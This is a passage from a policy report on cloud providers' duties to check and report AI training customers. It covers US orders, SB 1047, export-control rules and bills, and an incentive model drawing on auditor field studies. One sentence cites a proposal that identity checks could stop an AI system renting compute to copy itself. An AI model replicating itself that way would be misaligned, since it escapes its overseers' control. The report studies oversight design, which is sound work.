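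More detailed measurements reveal more about the model itself. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights. A regulator that wanted more certainty about training would therefore have to collect data that could also expose trade secrets. Lu describes a similar trade-off, in which the facts that the government can most easily demand are the least useful for judging whether a model is dangerous.

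Developers also have a commercial reason to object, as Anthropic's warning to investors about its suppliers shows. A neutral cloud provider would hold the same records but have no model of its own to improve with them, so developers might accept closer monitoring from it than from Google or Amazon.

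## Customer checks and reporting duties for clouds: the record of laws and rules

Cloud providers have records that would reveal most large training runs, but governments have rarely required them to share those records. Since 2021, two US presidential orders, a draft Commerce Department rule and a California bill were meant to make cloud providers check their customers or report on them, but none led to a working requirement for AI. The main rule now in force dates from November 2026 and concerns Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

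### The 2021 order and the first KYC proposal for AI

In the first order, signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term, President Trump told the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring US infrastructure clouds to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers under false names and moved on before investigators could trace them, and it had nothing to do with training models. It set no minimum amount of computing power, so the rule would have applied to a small web host as well as to Amazon. Clouds had no duty under the order until the department wrote the rule, and it took three years to propose one.

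*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applied the same idea to AI. At that time, US clouds were not required to verify who was renting their advanced chips. Egan and Heim proposed that clouds should check any customer whose total compute use passed a threshold. Clouds could calculate that use from the chip-hours on the customer's bill, and the government would regularly revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Clouds would also keep records, look for signs of fraud and report customers that matched "high-risk" profiles.

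The government would write those profiles. Having to report every customer who fits one would leave a cloud provider less freedom to protect a favoured customer than having to report whoever it judged suspicious. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order providers to refuse particular customers.

Egan and Heim thought that regulating cloud access could be more precise than restricting chip sales. Exporters cannot take a chip back, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time and see how much compute that customer uses. They therefore opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies, which they expected to take business from American providers and push China to develop its own supply. They preferred to deny large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations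 subject to trade restrictions.

They also suggested that clouds, unlike banks, could use identity checks to stop an AI system if it tried to rent computing power to copy itself. The cloud would confirm that each customer was a genuine legal entity.

The proposal was less definite about companies that train models on their own chips. Egan and Heim wrote that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor their internal use and keep records, but left the question to further research. A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim co-wrote, applied the same duties to companies that supply their own compute.

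### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 assigned reporting duties to three groups. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. US cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but this duty required a further rule.

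The order defined a very large cluster as one with a peak rate of at least 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate. The duty to report such a cluster depended on having the chips, not on renting them out, so it applied equally to Google, Meta and a neutral cloud. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed collecting the developers' and cluster owners' reports every quarter. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finished the rule.

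The duty on clouds was part of a separate Commerce Department proposal, published in January 2024, that also carried out the 2021 order. Every US infrastructure cloud would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them. Each cloud would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, make foreign resellers do the same, and certify its compliance each year. If a cloud learned that a foreign customer was training a covered model, it would have had 15 days to report the training run.

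Identity checks would therefore have applied to hundreds of firms or more, most of which own few AI chips. Few of those firms would ever have had a training run to report. The proposal would also not have covered most frontier development, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American customers. Nor would it have covered Google's training of its own models, because Google was not selling itself a service.

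Cloud companies held different views. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft had already proposed KYC checks for AI and that its president, Brad Smith, had publicly called for them. NetChoice, a trade association that includes Amazon and Google, warned that reporting foreign training runs could deter international collaboration. Ramzanali records that civil society groups also objected, mainly to this proposed reporting requirement.

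When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he removed the instruction behind the proposal's reporting requirement but left in place his own 2021 order on identity checks. The Commerce Department had still not completed the rule when Ramzanali published his blueprint in September 2025. Ramzanali's sample bill would keep only the identity checks, which are less useful than the reporting requirement for detecting training runs.

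### California's duty to check and shut down

California's legislature passed a stronger set of duties in August 2024. SB 1047, best known for its safety requirements for developers, also covered anyone operating a computing cluster above the same 10^20 threshold as the federal order. Before a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to identify the customer, record how it was paying, and assess whether it intended to train such a model, then keep the records for seven years.

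SB 1047 also required operators to be able to shut down all the resources that such a customer was using to train or run models, which none of the federal proposals described above did. This would have given cloud operators an enforcement role in addition to record keeping, though the bill did not specify exactly when they had to use the power.

At the time, perhaps ten companies had or were building clusters that large. The bill's duties on developers covered models built by integrated firms, but its customer checks would not have. If Google had divested its lab, Google's cloud would have had to check the lab as a customer and be able to shut down the computing it provided to the lab.

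An early version of SB 1047 would also have required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and barred them from unlawful discrimination in pricing or access. California's legislators therefore saw no contradiction between requiring operators to check customers and requiring them to treat customers fairly. Bills to separate cloud computing from AI development could also impose both duties.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used. He did not cite the bill's cluster rules as a problem, but California's next frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, regulates developers and places no similar duty on cloud providers. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers.

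### Regulating clouds through chip exports

After 2024, federal rules regulated clouds mainly through the chips they buy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for some buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the rule also updated an authorisation for approved data centres and introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

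Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company in China that receives certain US chips must run KYC checks on its own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The KYC requirement is hard to enforce because US officials would have to find out what a cloud in China was doing for its customers. The rule also limits total shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

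Chinese developers could also rent chips elsewhere. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains why US law allowed this. In 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that position in 2014. A company in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not have bought them.

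### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies while the bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The bureau has to enforce the rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release.

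The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will provide a large amount of compute to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau will decide each application on its merits. The rule still does not treat renting compute as an export.

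Responsibility can pass from the chip's seller to the data center's operator. If an operator abroad bought chips to serve European customers and later began serving a Chinese developer on a large scale, the change of use would require a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips at that point, even if they took no part in the original sale. The rule also covers mostly foreign machines that contain only a few US chips, which some other export controls exempt.

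The new requirement appears not to cover chips that a company buys and uses within the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and the bureau says its purpose is to control overseas data centers. If that reading is correct, a Chinese company could still rent more than the threshold from a data center in Virginia without triggering the licence requirement. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have required the cloud provider to identify that customer.

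#### What a company has to know

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. So a cloud provider could not safely ignore signs that a new customer in Singapore had a parent company in Shanghai.

The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own them, directly or indirectly. In practice this is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, but it does not require cloud providers to report each customer to the government. If a provider concludes that none of its customers are from the listed countries, no official has to review that conclusion.

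Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media sites show their users, are exempt because the bureau does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exemption therefore depends on the workload, which a cloud can observe only partly. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested distinguishes training from other work, but recommender systems are trained too. A cloud might therefore have to rely on its customer's description or ask to see more of the customer's software than it normally would.

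#### Converting the threshold into chips

The threshold of 12 million TPP is roughly 760 H100s. An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data center could therefore provide 757 H100s without a licence, but a 758th would take it over the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit would be 333 of those. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, it will take fewer chips to reach it as chips get faster.

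This limit is stricter than earlier proposals, since the cluster threshold in the 2023 order and in SB 1047 was about 67 times as high. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations and 14 months to perform 10^25. The bureau describes the threshold as enough computing power to train or run advanced models. It leaves a large margin of safety against training from scratch, and is more likely to affect companies that run finished models or adapt existing ones.

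The rule's preamble refers in one place to compute for "an entity" from a listed country and elsewhere to compute for "companies", which leaves unclear whether a data center must add its customers' compute together. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would be well below the limit individually but would exceed it combined. Morrison Foerster's description supports adding them together, since it refers to companies in the plural and to the aggregate at the data center.

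#### Linked data centers and separate companies

An operator cannot always avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings, because the threshold also applies to "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links.

Suppose an operator in Malaysia has three sites that each provide 316 H100s to the same Chinese developer, or about 5 million TPP per site and 15 million in total. The operator needs a licence if the sites work as one system, but apparently not if they are independent. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves customers from listed countries from the rest, which suggests that network design could determine whether an operator needs a licence.

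The test depends on how the data centers work together, not on who owns them. This leaves a gap when a customer uses unrelated clouds. A Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s from each of ten clouds whose data centers were not linked, for a total of 7,570 chips, and no cloud would exceed the threshold. If the developer could make the chips work together as efficiently as a single cluster, they would perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks.

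Chips spread across ten sites usually work together much less efficiently than chips at one site, but the distributed training methods that Kryś and colleagues describe could narrow the difference. The customer might then have linked the ten data centers without telling their operators. The bureau could argue that the rule applied, but it would have trouble showing that any operator knew the sites were linked. To close this gap, it would need each cloud provider to report customers below the threshold, as with the domestic thresholds in the previous sections.

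#### Existing services and American companies

Some data centers were already providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from listed countries when the bureau published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect. According to the preamble's wording, applying by then is not enough. Data centers that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which matters most to operators planning to buy more US chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about these earlier arrangements contestable, so the rule may face a legal challenge.

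Another part of the rule favours American companies. It requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a local competitor can.

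The exemption applies only to the licence for those five countries. If Amazon's Singapore data center provided more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer, the licence requirement for remote access would still apply. The exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether it develops models, so it treats Amazon and a neutral American cloud the same.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. A Malaysian regulator might therefore start checking clouds even if Malaysia has no AI law of its own.

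#### How many firms it affects

The rule could impose duties on a large number of firms compared with other compute rules. Any data center abroad with a few hundred modern AI chips could come under it, depending on its customers. Built In counts more than 100 neoclouds worldwide, which suggests that more than 100 companies, not counting chip exporters, have to check at least some customers. Far fewer are likely to need a licence.

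The new rule covers a Chinese integrated firm's own models but not an American firm's, however large they are. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going, and the new rule covers compute that a data center provides "to or for" such a company. A Chinese developer would not avoid the rule by moving its lab or its cloud into a subsidiary abroad, because coverage depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

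### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would address the 2009 position by giving the Commerce Department power to control remote access to restricted technology as well as physical exports. The department could regulate the rental itself, including rentals from data centers in the United States, without relying on what someone knew when the chips were shipped. Like the November rule, the act would apply to foreign users, so it would not cover an American lab's training.

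The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar proposed in June 2026, relies on voluntary reporting by clouds. A voluntary scheme costs little and avoids some of the constitutional questions that Lu raises about compelled disclosure. But it lets a cloud choose whether to report a valuable customer, and the clouds with the most to hide can decline to take part.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had also made three broader proposals on frontier AI: Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put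 government evaluators inside AI companies.

These central duties concern developers and their models, so they would cover Gemini whether Google trained it on its own chips or on rented ones. The regulator would not have to decide whether Google's lab was a customer. It would still benefit from clouds' records when checking what a developer had told it.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act also regulates the developer. A company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, but the cloud provider that rents it the chips has no such duty. Cloud providers must report serious cybersecurity incidents under a separate EU directive, NIS2, so authorities could learn of a model stolen from a data center, but not of an ordinary training run.

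China's general identity-check rules reach cloud customers. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to verify the real identities of users of specified services and to assist the police and state security agencies. Chinese clouds routinely ask customers to register under their real names. These rules apply regardless of how much compute a customer uses. China's rules on generative AI place duties on the companies that offer AI services to the public. Neither the EU nor China appears to require clouds to report large training runs as such.

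### Who has the duty under each measure

The table compares the main measures. Where the text has no official estimate of the number of firms, the table's figure is a rough judgment based on the ownership data and the threshold.

| Measure | Who has the duty | Approximate number of firms | Does it cover an American integrated firm's own models? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 order | US infrastructure clouds with foreign customers | Hundreds or more | No | Still needs a rule |
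| Egan and Heim's scheme | Clouds that supply compute above a threshold | Tens | Possibly | Proposal |
| 2023 order, reports from developers and cluster owners | Developers and owners of very large clusters | At most 15 | Yes | Revoked in 2025 |
| January 2024 proposal | US infrastructure clouds with foreign customers | Hundreds or more | No | Unfinished in September 2025 |
| SB 1047, customer checks | Operators of very large clusters | About 10 | No, but its developer duties did | Vetoed in 2024 |
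| November 2026 rule | Chip exporters and data centers abroad | More than 100 | No | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on the rules the Commerce Department writes | Unknown | No | House passed it in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers | At least 12 | Yes | In force |

All the measures that cover an integrated firm's own models regulate developers or chip owners. Rules about cloud customers don't cover those models, except possibly under Egan and Heim's broader definition. So the regulators who know the most about frontier labs have mostly relied on what the labs report about themselves.

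### What separation would change under these rules

Separation would change very little under the November 2026 rule. If Google divested its cloud, the new company would still have its headquarters in the United States, and so would a lab that stayed with Google. The cloud would not need a licence to serve the lab and would not have to report the lab's training runs to the government.

If Google sold the cloud instead of giving its shareholders shares in it, the location of the buyer's headquarters would matter. With a buyer headquartered in Japan, for example, the cloud would lose the exemption for American companies and would need a licence for new chips in Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries. A 12-month deadline for separation, as in Ramzanali's bill, could make a foreign buyer harder to reject if few American companies could afford the price.

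After a split, the January 2024 proposal would have had the odd result of making a cloud's duties depend on the lab's nationality. An American lab would have become a customer of the cloud, but not a foreign one, so the cloud would have had no duty to identify it or report its training. If Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had become an independent British company, its cloud would have had to verify its identity and report any covered training run.

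Separation would help more with a KYC duty that also covered domestic customers. Of the 19 supply links among the nine large companies, 14 are already contracts between different companies, and a split would raise that number to 18 if the labs rented from their former clouds. The duty would then cover every link except Meta's use of its own chips. The same six clouds would have to carry out the checks before and after the split.

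The 2023 order's reporting duty applied to anyone with a large cluster. Under a similar duty, seven of the nine companies would have to report before a split, and seven or eleven companies would have to afterwards, depending on whether the four labs kept large clusters. A duty on developers would apply to seven companies both before and after a split.

Legislators could also cover internal labs without separating them from cloud businesses, either by extending the duty to firms that supply their own computing or by treating a lab as a customer of its parent's cloud. Either definition would cover all five internal links, including Meta's, which separation would leave out. However, one company would still keep both the lab's records and the cloud's.

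Whether a cloud is integrated or neutral would matter most where the law lets the provider decide whether to report. Under a voluntary scheme like the Cloud Security Act, Google could choose not to report its own lab without breaking any rule. A split would at least give that choice to another company. But if Congress also passed Ramzanali's bill, that company would have to be sure that the bill's limits on using customers' private information allowed it to report.

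## Do gatekeepers without a stake enforce rules better? Incentives and field experiments

Even a legal duty to report leaves a cloud provider some choice. Its staff decide how closely to question a customer's explanation and whether to report a doubtful case, and its managers may break the law if they expect to get away with it. Whether a neutral provider would behave better than an integrated one depends largely on what each stands to lose. Economists have studied similar incentives among pollution auditors, company-formation agents, vehicle inspectors and credit rating agencies, all of whom are paid by the customers they check.

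### When a cloud would report a customer

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. He used the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Cloud providers fit this description because a developer that rents its chips cannot train without a provider.

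According to a University of Chicago dissertation by Huang, Kraakman held that a suitable gatekeeper must be able to detect or stop misconduct, be able to do so more cheaply than the authorities, and already have some incentive to do it. Cloud providers do well on the first two conditions, since they hold usage records and can close accounts, but their incentive is much more doubtful.

A cloud that cares only about money will report a violation if the expected penalty for silence is greater than the cost of reporting:

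*p* × *F* > *π* + *s* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities discover that the cloud provider failed to report, *F* is the penalty, *π* is the profit the provider would lose if it lost the customer, *s* is the share of the customer that the provider owns, and *L* is the fall in the customer's value after a report.

As an invented example, suppose a cloud provider earns $2 billion a year in profit from an AI developer worth $500 billion, and owns 15% of it. Reporting the developer would cost the provider one year of that profit and reduce the developer's value by 2%, or $10 billion. The provider would lose $1.5 billion on its stake, bringing its total loss to $3.5 billion. If it sold the stake first, it would still lose the $2 billion in profit.

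If the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering the silence, the penalty has to exceed $17.5 billion before the sale and $10 billion after it. Real penalties can be far smaller. Huang mentions an $85 million fine on HSBC for inadequate monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing. With the same 20% chance of discovery, the expected cost of that fine would be $17 million, less than 1% of the profit at risk in the example.

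The benefit of selling the stake depends on how easily the cloud provider could replace the customer. When chips are scarce, the provider might rent them to someone else within three months and lose only $0.5 billion. The table shows the penalty needed in each case, in billions of dollars, and also includes an in-house lab with the same value as the outside developer.

| Customer | Profit at risk | Loss on shares | Penalty needed at a 20% chance of discovery |
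|---|---|---|---|
| Outside developer, 15% stake | 2 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| Outside developer, no stake | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Outside developer, 15% stake, chips easy to rent again | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Outside developer, no stake, chips easy to rent again | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| In-house lab | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Divestiture therefore removes 43% of the cost of reporting if the cloud provider would lose a year's profit, and 75% if the provider can quickly find another customer. It matters most for an in-house lab, because the parent company bears the whole $10 billion loss. If the lab became an independent customer worth $2 billion a year to the provider, the penalty needed would fall from $50 billion to $10 billion.

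These penalties are somewhat too high, because if a violation came to light anyway, the cloud would also lose its customer and its stake would lose value. Allowing for this lowers each penalty by a fifth. The calculation also assumes that a split changes the owners. If Google gave its existing shareholders shares in a new cloud company, the same people would own the cloud and the lab at first, and the cloud's managers might still hesitate to harm the lab.

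### The temptation to report a rival

An integrated cloud can also have a reason to report too much. If a reported rival lost $10 billion in value and the cloud's own lab captured a quarter of it, the company would gain $2.5 billion and lose $2 billion in profit from the rival as a customer. Reporting would therefore leave it $500 million better off, even if the law imposed no penalty for failing to report. It might then report the rival on weak evidence, or ask the rival for far more documents than it asked of a developer it partly owned.

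Some companies have both motives towards the same customer. Google owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it. In the example, a cloud with a 15% stake and a competing lab would lose $3.5 billion and gain $2.5 billion by reporting, so the two biases would largely cancel out. They would not cancel out if the customer were a competitor in which the cloud had no stake, or the cloud's own lab.

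Separation would remove both the stake and the competing lab. But the cloud provider would still have more to lose by reporting a large customer than a small one, so it could treat its former lab and that lab's rivals equally and still favour them all over a start-up. The studies below examine leniency and provide little evidence about malicious reports, since the gatekeepers in them did not compete with the firms they checked.

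### Ownership, payment and competition

A gatekeeper may own part of its customer, depend on the customer's payments, or fear losing the customer to a competitor. Ownership determines *s* in the formula, while payment and competition determine *π*. People often call all three a conflict of interest, but a law can remove one and leave the others. Most of the evidence from other industries concerns payment and competition.

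*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Toffel, 2017) explains that when companies choose and pay their own monitors, the monitors have a reason to play down problems they find, either to keep the client or to sell it other services. A cloud provider has both reasons, since a developer that rents chips may also buy storage and networking.

#### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

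The best evidence that changing these incentives works comes from Gujarat, India. Many of the state's most polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The plants choose and pay the auditors. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473 (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

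They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings.

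Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The error was even larger for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit and the engineers found that 59% did. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements, because the price of an audit was often too low to cover them all.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that could not choose or pay them, so better recruitment cannot explain the result. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved.

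The conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues describe came from fees and repeat business, not from owning shares. It persisted even though the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's licence and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A neutral cloud provider would be in a similar position, because its customers would still choose and pay it.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all of them. But two comparisons that were not randomised suggest that independent checks can improve reporting even without a change in who pays. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old system if engineers had recently checked their work at another plant.

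#### Company-formation agents and identity checks

Company-formation agents more closely resemble cloud providers with KYC duties. They set up companies for customers, and international standards require them to identify those customers. Criminals try to avoid being identified because an untraceable shell company, which has no real business, can hide who owns money.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted shell companies. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. The study covers more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 fictitious people, according to Sharman's account on the Global Anticorruption Blog ("Global Shell Games", 2014).

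Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) randomly varied the contents of their emails to test what made agents follow the rules. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* reports that agents were less likely to comply when the customer offered to pay a premium. When customers posed a corruption risk, fewer agents replied, but compliance also fell. Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall.

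The premium made a customer more valuable without giving the agent any ownership, so it raised *π* and left *s* at zero. The result is the most direct experimental evidence here that a gatekeeper with no stake becomes less careful when a customer is worth more. Separating clouds from AI developers would not reduce the value of a large customer.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) used data on 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that agents in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, complied significantly less than those in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded to mentions of international law. Most large cloud providers are American, so a law requiring identity checks may not be enough to make them carry out the checks properly.

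### What competition does to strictness

#### Vehicle emissions tests

New York State licenses private garages and dealers to test vehicle emissions, and it fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. It compared pass rates at facilities with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for vehicle model, age, mileage, area and year.

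Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so this amounts to passing a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect. Facilities had good reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year and might take profitable repair work elsewhere.

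The study was observational, and Bennett and colleagues say that their results do not prove that competition caused the leniency. Their more detailed comparisons make other explanations less likely. Competition raised pass rates for models from before 2001, which mechanics could more easily manipulate into passing, but had almost no effect on newer models. It also had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to change facilities.

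New facilities responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate of a facility in its first year by about 0.29 percentage points, roughly four times the effect on an established facility. New facilities with no competitors nearby were stricter than average, which suggests that new facilities were lenient to win customers from competitors.

Leniency therefore increased most at new facilities and among customers who were willing to switch. Supporters of separation want the cloud market to have more new providers and more customers willing to switch. The results for newer cars suggest that making the readings harder to falsify would help. For clouds, that could mean using tamper-resistant meters or comparing the provider's records with the developer's.

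#### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the rating business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch gained market share at different rates.

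As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. In one calculation, firms with a poor Standard & Poor's rating were 7.7 times as likely as firms with a good one to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries where borrowing was increasing. Company accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so default was no harder to predict there. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation for accuracy because it expects to profit from it later. Competition reduces those future profits and therefore the reward for being strict.

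This market is a better comparison for clouds than New York's thousands of garages, because a few large firms dominate it and serve large companies. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. The equivalent for a cloud would be treating its largest customers most leniently.

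Competition need not produce this result. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that a market with many small competitors is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. For example, a neutral cloud might specialise in strict security for governments and banks, and could then lose business if it ignored its own rules. Its staff might overlook late paperwork but refuse to overlook a customer they thought was building something catastrophic.

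### The limited evidence on ownership

The closest comparison between types of ownership comes from the New York data, which include 442 facilities where organisations such as police departments, universities and utilities tested only their own vehicles. These facilities were in the same position as an integrated firm checking its own lab. Their pass rates did not rise when other facilities were nearby. Where none were nearby, their pass rate was 4.3 percentage points lower than that of public facilities, after Bennett and colleagues accounted for vehicle model, age and mileage.

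Owners were therefore stricter than outsiders in this case. That is weak support for letting AI companies check themselves, because a utility loses little when a van fails a test and may want to know that it needs repairs, while an AI lab that had to stop a training run could lose billions of dollars. Police cars and utility vans may also get harder use than private cars with the same mileage, which could explain part of the difference. Still, an in-house checker does not have to please customers who can go elsewhere.

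Pierce and Toffel (2013) offer more support for separation in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*. They also used millions of vehicle tests, and found that particular product ranges and forms of governance made private testers less prone to leniency. A gatekeeper's other products can therefore affect how well it checks customers, as supporters of separation argue. But the study looked at garages' other products, not at owning shares in customers, and it does not show that a gatekeeper with only one line of business is always stricter.

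### What separation would change

The table compares how gatekeepers differed in the four main studies with what would change if cloud providers could no longer develop AI models or own companies that do.

| | Ownership of the customer | Payment | Competition for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors | No change | A central fund replaced payment by the plant | Plants could no longer choose their auditor |
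| Company-formation agents | No change | Some customers offered a premium | No change |
| Vehicle testers | Some facilities tested their own vehicles | The state fixed the price | The number of nearby competitors varied |
| Credit rating agencies | No change | Borrowers paid throughout | Fitch gained market share |
| Structural separation of clouds | Removed | Unchanged for outside customers, but former in-house labs start to pay | Could increase |

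None of the studies tested the main change separation would make. In the experiment that greatly improved reporting, the researchers stopped customers from choosing and paying their gatekeeper. Separation would give in-house labs that power. Google's lab, for example, would start paying for its chips and could threaten to switch providers.

That would still be an improvement if the parent now has a strong reason to protect its own lab. In the invented example, separation replaces a potential loss of $10 billion with one of $2 billion. But if the lab were worth $50 billion and still brought the cloud $2 billion a year in profit after the split, a 2% fall in the lab's value would cost the parent only $1 billion. The cloud would then have more reason to stay silent after the split than the parent had before it.

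Competition among cloud providers would probably increase only later, if new providers entered the market or switching became cheaper. A nondiscrimination duty would not fully solve the problem, since a provider could comply by being equally lenient to all customers.

### What carries over to a few very large customers

The average facility in New York carried out about 600 tests a year, so losing one driver would barely have affected its income. Some data centers, by contrast, serve only one developer. If gatekeepers relax their checks to keep small customers, a cloud provider would have much more reason to relax them for a developer that is a data center's only customer.

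Large customers cannot always leave quickly, though. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so it could not punish one of them by leaving next month, although it could leave SpaceX with 90 days' notice. A long contract can therefore protect a cloud provider that reports a customer, as long as the customer survives and keeps paying, but the provider would still risk losing the next contract.

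Leniency is also a smaller part of what a cloud sells. A driver wants a pass and a polluting plant wants a clean report, but a developer mainly wants access to chips. New York's fixed price meant that garages could not compete by charging less, whereas clouds can compete on price, speed and reliability. A developer with nothing to hide would probably choose a cheaper cloud over a more lenient one. The danger comes mainly from developers with something to hide, and the studies do not estimate how many there are.

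Checking is also easier because there are few large customers. Engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the measurements, but a regulator with only five or ten frontier developers to follow could check every large training run. This would raise *p*, the chance of discovering that a cloud had stayed silent, and could do more than divestiture. In the invented example, raising *p* from 20% to 80% would reduce the penalty needed from $17.5 billion to about $4.4 billion, even if the cloud kept its stake. Selling the stake without better checks would reduce the penalty only to $10 billion.

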